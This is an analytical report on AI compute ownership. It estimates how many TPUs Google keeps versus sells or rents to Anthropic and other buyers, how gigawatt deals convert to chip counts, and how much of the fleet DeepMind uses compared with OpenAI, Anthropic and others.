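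Fluidstack, an AI cloud company, rents space at five sites from the developers that own the buildings, such as TeraWulf and Cipher, which started as cryptocurrency miners. Fluidstack installs and tests the TPUs, and Anthropic pays it for the space and related services. Google has promised the developers' lenders that it will cover part of their losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. At TeraWulf's Lake Mariner site, Google could also take over the lease.

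Patel and colleagues attribute this arrangement to Google's slow contracting. Google is short of power, but can take up to three years to sign with a new data-centre company. Guaranteeing Fluidstack's rent gets TPUs into buildings much sooner.

None of this makes Google the owner of the chips at those sites. If Google took over the Lake Mariner lease, it would control a building containing another company's TPUs. Google also invests in Anthropic, and can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, but its stake doesn't make it the owner of the hardware Anthropic uses.

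The table shows how each arrangement affects Google's fleet.

| Arrangement | Owner of the chips | In Google's fleet? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic rents from Google Cloud | Google | Yes |
| Anthropic leases from AI XPV Platform | AI XPV Platform | No |
| Google sells a TPU system to a customer | The customer, or its financing company | Not after the sale |
| Another cloud company buys TPUs and rents them out | That cloud company | No |

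Epoch AI could reasonably list the AI XPV chips under Anthropic or in its "Other" category. Either choice would keep them out of Google's total.

### Converting gigawatts to chips

Because companies announce TPU deals in gigawatts, analysts need to know how much power each chip uses. Epoch AI assumes about 1,700 watts of IT power per Ironwood, including its share of the rest of the server and the network. For one gigawatt of IT power:

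1,000,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.7 kilowatts ≈ 590,000 chips

590,000 × 2.33 ≈ 1.4 million H100e

If the gigawatt also has to cover cooling and other overhead, at Google's average ratio of 1.09, the number of chips falls to about 540,000.

The bigger uncertainty is the figure of 1,700 watts per chip. Google's power figure for an Ironwood pod implies 1,080 watts per chip, at which a gigawatt would run 930,000 chips, or 2.2 million H100e. The lower figure may leave out some supporting equipment, and the higher one may overestimate how much power that equipment needs.

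The Fluidstack sites offer a rough test. The table converts their planned IT capacity into Ironwoods using both figures.

| Site | Capacity (MW) | Chips at 1,700 W | Chips at 1,080 W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | 378 | 222,000 | 350,000 |
| Barber Lake | 207 | 122,000 | 192,000 |
| Abernathy | 168 | 99,000 | 156,000 |
| River Bend | 245 | 144,000 | 227,000 |
| Meridian Arc | 430 | 253,000 | 398,000 |
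| Total | 1,428 | 840,000 | 1,320,000 |

At 1,700 watts per chip, the five sites would hold 840,000 chips, the number that Anthropic's $21 billion of orders would buy at $25,000 each. This supports the higher power figure, but the match could be a coincidence. The $25,000 price is an estimate, and Anthropic may fill some of the space with newer chips.

The $34.5 billion AI XPV debt comes to about $58,000 per chip if it covers 590,000 chips, more than twice the price that Patel and colleagues' figures imply. Some of the gap could come from equipment that Broadcom doesn't supply. The deal could also cover much more than one gigawatt, or include newer and more expensive chips. The size of the loan therefore doesn't give a reliable chip count.

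The $161.2 billion of leases through Broadcom gives a rough idea of how much capacity Anthropic has under contract. At about $35 billion per gigawatt, it would pay for 4 or 5 gigawatts, depending on interest. That is close to the first gigawatt plus the 3.5 gigawatts from April. It is far less than the 15 gigawatts that Broadcom expects Anthropic to need in 2027 and 2028, but much of that demand is probably still a forecast.

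The 2027 deals are for TPUs later than Ironwood, so chip counts based on Ironwood's power use are uncertain. At Ironwood's 1,700 watts per chip, 5 gigawatts would run 2.9 million TPUs, but it would run fewer if the newer chips use more power.

### Anthropic's share of 2026 production

Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic would get 10–20% of the TPUs made in 2026. It got about 15% by dividing roughly 600,000 chips, one gigawatt's worth, by forecasts of more than 4 million for the year.

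Production now looks lower than those forecasts. Broadcom shipped about 1.7 million TPUs in the first three quarters. If shipments grow 30% in the fourth, in line with Broadcom's revenue forecast, it will ship about a million more, for a total of about 2.7 million. The next table compares that total with forecasts from DIGITIMES (3.4 million) and GF Securities (4.5 million).

| Chips Anthropic gets in 2026 | Share of 2.7 million | Share of 3.4 million | Share of 4.5 million |
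|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 (half a gigawatt) | 11% | 9% | 7% |
| 600,000 (one gigawatt) | 22% | 18% | 13% |
| 930,000 (one gigawatt at 1,080 W) | 34% | 27% | 21% |

With the latest shipment estimates, a full gigawatt would be slightly more than Epoch AI's 20%, but these percentages include chips that Anthropic rents from Google. If Anthropic bought 40% of the 600,000 chips through Broadcom, as in Patel and colleagues' original split, only 240,000 chips, or 9% of 2.7 million, would be outside Google's fleet. That share would be higher if the $11 billion order shifted the balance towards purchases.

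### What Anthropic has received so far

No company has published a count of the TPUs delivered to Anthropic. The clearest evidence of substantial deliveries is Tan's remark in September about high-volume Ironwood shipments. Epoch AI reported in August that deployment of the AI XPV racks had begun.

The financing schedule suggests a rough minimum. AI XPV's lenders release money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, and expect to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027. If they pay about $2 billion a month from August 2026, they will have released $8 billion by early December, or 23% of the total. 23% of one gigawatt is about 140,000 chips. The number could be lower if deliveries started slowly, or higher if the deal covers more than a gigawatt or other companies own some of Anthropic's chips.

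At the other extreme, Broadcom could deliver both orders in full by the end of the year, or about 840,000 chips at $25,000 each. The bank Mizuho seems to have expected something like this. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom expands Anthropic deal to 3.5GW of Google TPU capacity from 2027* reports Mizuho's forecast that Broadcom would earn $21 billion from Anthropic in 2026 and $42 billion in 2027. A total of between 140,000 and 840,000 chips by the end of 2026 therefore seems plausible, but the evidence doesn't support a more precise estimate.

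Most of the capacity Anthropic has signed for has not yet been delivered. On 30 June it had about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. That total covers buildings and power as well as chips, so it can't be converted into a number of TPUs.

Anthropic can also receive chips before it has anywhere to run them. Asked about Broadcom's cautious forecast in September, Tan said the company could "ship significantly more" but questioned whether customers could deploy the chips on time, according to CRN. Developers of the Fluidstack sites raised the money before construction began, so the planned 1.43 gigawatts isn't evidence that TPUs are running there.

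The number of TPUs Anthropic has rented from Google is even less clear. Patel and colleagues reported in November 2025 that Google had already built a substantial facility for Anthropic, but they gave no chip count.

### Other customers

Anthropic is the only outside company with published TPU commitments on this scale. The evidence that other companies buy or rent TPUs ranges from a public announcement to speculation.

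Oracle has the firmest plans. It announced in October 2026 that it would offer Google's 8t and 8i chips through its cloud service from 2027. According to Parekh, The Information reported that Oracle is buying the chips, so they would belong to Oracle's fleet, not Google's. Oracle hasn't disclosed how many it will buy, but the chips should have little or no effect on the 2026 figures.

The evidence for OpenAI is weaker. The Information reported in the same week that OpenAI plans to buy TPUs, but the terms are unknown. OpenAI has also advertised for an engineer to lead work on adapting its best models to TPUs, which suggests serious interest but doesn't show that it has signed a contract.

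Sources disagree about OpenAI's earlier use of TPUs. Parekh writes that OpenAI began renting them through Google Cloud in 2025 and then said it had no current plans to use them. Patel and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that OpenAI hadn't deployed any. They argued that it had still saved about 30% on its Nvidia chips, because Nvidia offered better terms to keep it from switching. Since a company can gain from talks with Google without buying or renting TPUs, reports of talks are weak evidence of future purchases.

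Patel and colleagues called Meta a big TPU customer in November 2025, but also listed it among companies that could sign further deals. Data Center Frontier's *Inside Anthropic’s Multi-Cloud AI Factory* describes Google as courting Meta, and Parekh includes Meta in a chart of TPU customers. None of the three sources gives a contract value or chip count, so there is no sound basis for subtracting a particular amount from Google's fleet.

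The evidence is thinnest for xAI and Safe Superintelligence (SSI), an AI research startup. Patel and colleagues named both only as possible customers.

| Company | Evidence | Chips to subtract from Google's fleet in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed contracts, and deliveries confirmed by Broadcom | Roughly 140,000–840,000 |
| Oracle | Public announcement for 2027, reported purchase | Probably none |
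| OpenAI | Reported plan to buy, job advertisement | None yet |
| Meta | Reports without quantities | Unknown |
| SSI and xAI | Named as prospects | None |

Other buyers may account for some of the TPU system sales that helped Google Cloud grow in the third quarter of 2026. Kurian mentioned demand from AI labs, financial firms and other businesses, but some of those customers may be renting TPUs.

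Adding Google's system sales to Anthropic's purchases from Broadcom could count some TPUs twice. Broadcom says it sells only chips, yet AI XPV buys complete racks, and the companies haven't explained who sells it those racks. If Google does, its system sales could include TPUs already counted as Broadcom's deliveries for Anthropic.

### What Google keeps

From 2026, an analyst has to calculate the growth of Google's TPU fleet like this:

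growth = TPUs made − TPUs sold to others − TPUs held for resale − retired TPUs

Rentals don't appear in the formula because Google keeps those chips.

The two cases below show how outside ownership of TPUs affects the growth of Google's fleet in the third calendar quarter of 2026. Somala and You estimate that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs that quarter, worth 2 million H100e. In the low case, outside owners get 10% of the chips, the bottom of Epoch AI's range for Anthropic. In the high case, they get 280,000, a third of the 840,000 that Anthropic's two Broadcom orders might buy. The growth rates are calculated as if Google owned the TPUs delivered by the end of June, worth 5.6 million H100e.

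| | All chips credited to Google | Low outside purchases | High outside purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for outside owners | 0 | 80,000 | 280,000 |
| Chips for Google | 800,000 | 720,000 | 520,000 |
| Added to Google's fleet (millions of H100e) | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Growth in the quarter | 36% | 32% | 23% |

Counting every TPU as Google's would overstate its new computing power by 11% in the low case and 54% in the high case. Even in the high case, Google added far more computing power in the quarter than the roughly 0.8 million H100e of TPUs it received a year earlier.

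Both cases may still overstate what Google added to its own fleet, because some of the chips it received could be awaiting resale. If it had set aside 50,000 chips, for example, its fleet would have gained about 0.1 million H100e less. Alphabet's growing inventory suggests that Google is holding some TPUs for customers, but it doesn't show how many. A breakdown of Broadcom's sales by customer wouldn't show this either, since Broadcom would count those chips as sales to Google.

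The gap between TPU production and Google's fleet is likely to widen in 2027. If Anthropic gets 2.9 million chips through Broadcom, roughly equivalent to 5 gigawatts, it would receive 36% of the 8 million TPUs DIGITIMES forecasts for the year, not counting any for Oracle or OpenAI. Google would keep about 5 million at most, still more than all the TPUs Broadcom is likely to ship in 2026.

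## How much of the fleet Google's own AI work can use

Google's AI lab, Google DeepMind, shares the company's running chips with cloud customers and with products such as Search, advertising and YouTube. Outsiders know little about how Google divides them, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) lists DeepMind's total among its least certain estimates.

### The split between Cloud and the rest of Google

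Google has disclosed only how it divides its computing power between Google Cloud and everything else. Ashkenazi, Alphabet's finance chief, said in spring 2025 that the company expected to allocate about half to Cloud that year. In February 2026, she told investors that just over half of Alphabet's machine-learning compute would go to Cloud that year.

Both figures were plans, and Alphabet hasn't published the actual split for either year. It is unclear whether the 2026 figure covers the whole fleet or only new chips, since Ashkenazi gave it while explaining how Alphabet allocates capital spending. This makes little difference because the two years' figures are so close.

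The split can also change within a year. Ashkenazi said at a conference in March 2026 that Google mostly uses TPUs for its own work and moves capacity to where it is needed, according to a transcript from Alphabet (2026).

Cloud's half includes most of the computing power that runs Gemini for businesses, which pay by usage or subscribe to Gemini Enterprise. Alphabet says Google had sold more than 8 million Gemini Enterprise seats by February. When a bank's employees use Gemini this way, the chips count as Cloud's even though they run DeepMind's model. The rest of Cloud's half goes to customers that rent chips, such as Anthropic, and to running models from other developers.

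### Epoch AI's estimate for DeepMind

Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's computing power by adding DeepMind's share of Cloud's half of the fleet to its share of the internal half. The total includes research, training and running Gemini for businesses and consumers. The table shows the inputs for the end of 2025.

| Input | Median | 90% interval | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power Google owned (millions of H100e) | 4.98 | 4.25–5.85 | Estimates of TPU and Nvidia purchases |
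| Share running | 69% | 55–88% | Assumed deployment lag |
| Cloud's share | 50% | 45–55% | Ashkenazi's statements |
| DeepMind's share of Cloud's half | 35% | 20–61% | Mostly guesswork |
| DeepMind's share of the internal half | 57% | 40–81% | Mostly guesswork |

The first two rows give a running fleet of 3.42 million H100e. DeepMind's part is then:

3.42 million × (50% × 35% + 50% × 57%) ≈ 1.57 million H100e

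Epoch AI's simulation gives a median of 1.58 million H100e available for Google's own AI work, with a 90% interval of 1.01 to 2.55 million. At the medians, about 0.6 million H100e run Gemini for Cloud customers. The remaining 1.0 million, approximately, are for DeepMind's research and training, the Gemini app, and the AI-written summaries in Google Search.

Cloud's share is the only disclosed input, and it barely affects the result. Raising it from 45% to 55% lowers the estimate from 1.61 million to 1.54 million H100e, because DeepMind's assumed shares of the two halves aren't very different. Those two shares are guesses, and they matter much more. The next table varies them and gives the results in millions of H100e, with the running fleet kept at 3.42 million and Cloud's share at 50%.

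| DeepMind's share of Cloud's half | 40% of internal half | 57% of internal half | 80% of internal half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.03 | 1.32 | 1.71 |
| 35% | 1.28 | 1.57 | 1.97 |
| 60% | 1.71 | 2.00 | 2.39 |

Each ten-point change in either guess changes the estimate by about 0.17 million H100e. The estimate also depends on the size of the running fleet. If 4 million H100e were running, as Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 using a one-quarter lag, DeepMind's 46% would be 1.84 million.

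### Evidence for the two guesses

Epoch AI compares Google with Anthropic to estimate how much of Cloud's half went to business use of Gemini. Anthropic probably sold more AI services to businesses than Google did in 2025, and it probably used less than 1 million H100e to run its models for all its customers. Google is therefore unlikely to have needed more than 1 million H100e for business use of Gemini. This assumes that Google used about as much computing power per dollar of sales as Anthropic, but it may have used more if it charged less or ran its models less efficiently.

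Google's preference for using TPUs internally suggests a similar limit. If all its running Nvidia chips, about 0.85 million H100e, served Cloud customers, Cloud's half would contain only about 0.86 million H100e of TPUs. If Gemini also ran only on TPUs, DeepMind's share of Cloud's half couldn't exceed 50%, which makes the bottom row of the table less likely. At Epoch AI's 35%, Anthropic and other customers would have had about 0.26 million H100e of TPUs to rent. About two-thirds of Google's running TPUs would have been doing internal work.

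The evidence on the internal half is more mixed. Alphabet's central spending, reported as "Alphabet-level activities", rose from $10.5 billion in 2024 to $16.8 billion in 2025. Alphabet says it consists mainly of shared AI research and development. OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development in 2025, including about $8 billion on computing power, which paid for roughly 0.9 million H100e.

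DeepMind could get more computing power for the same money because it uses Google's own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. Epoch AI puts the cost at under $1 per H100e-hour, or about $8,700 per H100e per year. If half of the $16.8 billion went to computing power at that price, DeepMind would have had nearly 1 million H100e for research alone. That is about the same as Epoch AI's median estimate for all of DeepMind's internal work, including the Gemini app, so the 57% guess could be too low. But nobody outside Google knows how much of the money went to computing power, and the category also includes legal costs and philanthropy.

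SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published Patel and colleagues' work, estimated that DeepMind's training uses about 40% of Google's total computing power. That would be 1.37 million H100e, or 80% of the half that Google uses internally. Adding 0.6 million for business use of Gemini would bring DeepMind's total to about 1.97 million, more than OpenAI's.

Such a high share would leave only about 0.34 million H100e for the Gemini app, Search, advertising and YouTube combined. Meta's compute use suggests Google needs much more. By Epoch AI's estimates, Meta had 1.72 million H100e running at the end of 2025 and used about 48% of it, or 0.83 million, mostly to choose the posts and advertisements people see. Google's advertising business brings in similar revenue. If Google needed the same 0.83 million, DeepMind would get at most 0.88 million, or 52% of the internal half, and DeepMind's total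 would be about 1.5 million.

Google also uses AI for translation, maps and self-driving cars, which would lower DeepMind's share further. The comparison with Meta is rough because Meta doesn't disclose its split and Google may need less computing power to choose a search advertisement than Meta needs to choose a video. Still, if Cloud gets half the fleet, SemiAnalysis's 40% and a Meta-sized allocation for advertising can't both be right, because together they would need 2.2 million H100e and the internal half has only 1.71 million.

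Part of the disagreement may be about definitions. Google's advertising system now uses Gemini models to work out what a search means, so an analyst could assign the same chips to DeepMind or to advertising. Even chips that clearly run Gemini may not be available for research, since DeepMind couldn't use them for a training run without disrupting a product.

### DeepMind compared with other AI developers

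The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the computing power that five developers used in December 2025. SpaceXAI is the new name for xAI, which merged with SpaceX in February 2026.

| Developer | H100e used (millions) | 90% interval | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon and Google |
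| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX |

Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, but DeepMind used only about a tenth of what was running worldwide, roughly as much as OpenAI. DeepMind's interval contains all of OpenAI's, so either could have used more. DeepMind would have matched OpenAI's median if it had used 51% of Google's running fleet instead of 46%.

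The estimate for OpenAI is much firmer because the company disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's computing power from its reported cloud spending and got a similar result, 1.64 million H100e, but no such check exists for DeepMind.

The totals also differ in what they cover. DeepMind's includes the chips used to sell Gemini through Google Cloud, but OpenAI's probably leaves out the chips Microsoft used to sell OpenAI's models through its own cloud. Including them could raise OpenAI's total by up to about 25%, to 2.2 million H100e. At that upper limit, DeepMind would need about 64% of Google's running fleet to match OpenAI.

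A year earlier, DeepMind may have been slightly ahead. Epoch AI's medians for the end of 2024 are 0.42 million H100e for DeepMind, 0.38 million for OpenAI and 0.21 million for Anthropic. They imply that computing power grew in 2025 by a factor of 3.8 at DeepMind, 4.5 at OpenAI and 5.7 at Anthropic. But DeepMind's growth figure mostly reflects the growth of Google's whole fleet. Google didn't disclose Cloud's share for 2024, and Epoch AI calls its own guess for DeepMind's share that year "fairly unprincipled".

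### Renting out TPUs while short of computing power

Rentals can change the ranking of users, even though they don't change how much Google owns. If Google had moved 250,000 Trilliums, worth 0.23 million H100e, from DeepMind to Anthropic in December 2025, DeepMind's total would have fallen to 1.35 million H100e and Anthropic's would have risen to 1.42 million, putting Anthropic ahead.

The rentals planned for 2026 are much larger. The 600,000 Ironwoods that Anthropic originally arranged to rent would provide 1.4 million H100e, nearly as much as DeepMind used in total at the end of 2025. Google is adding chips quickly, so DeepMind's computing power can still grow, but its share of the running fleet could fall. Selling TPUs also leaves fewer for Google's own teams. Google recorded its first revenue from TPU system sales in the second quarter of 2026 and expects to record most of the revenue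 from the deals it has signed so far during 2027, according to Fierce Network's *Google Cloud surges, but Alphabet’s AI capex problem grows*.

Renting chips to customers such as Anthropic probably leaves fewer for Google teams that want them, such as DeepMind. Ashkenazi said in July that supply was still constrained and that demand was very strong both from cloud customers and within the company, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

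Google also plans to be among the first cloud companies to offer Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips. This is weaker evidence of a shortage, because Google buys Nvidia chips largely for its cloud customers.

Google's deal with SpaceX is stronger evidence of a shortage. The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026) reports that Google agreed to pay US$920 million a month for access to 110,000 Nvidia chips and related equipment. Tech Times' *Google Will Pay SpaceX $920 Million A Month For Nvidia GPU Capacity* (2026) reports that the contract runs from October 2026 to June 2029. Payments over that period would total about US$30 billion (the Straits Times headline uses Singapore dollars). Either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice. Google described the deal as "bridge capacity" to meet unexpectedly high demand for Gemini Enterprise.

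SpaceX's chips would provide Google with about 0.11 million H100e if they are all of the H100's generation, or 0.28 million if they are all Blackwells. Even the higher figure is less than 6% of the computing power Google owned at the end of 2025. Because SpaceX owns the chips, they add to what Google can use but not to its fleet.

The price is about $11.50 per chip-hour. If every chip were a Blackwell, that would be about $4.50 per H100e-hour, more than four times Epoch AI's estimate of what Google's own TPUs cost to run. Part of the difference covers SpaceX's profit, the other equipment and the option to leave early. Even so, Google would have little reason to pay that much if it had enough suitable chips of its own available.

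Google may have been short of buildings or electricity, though, rather than TPUs. Ashkenazi said outside capacity was a bridge while Google's data centres and servers caught up with demand, according to Futurum's *Alphabet Q2 FY 2026*. Google is also arranging more space for its own chips. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by the end of September Alphabet had signed $130.5 billion of data-centre and energy leases that had not yet started.
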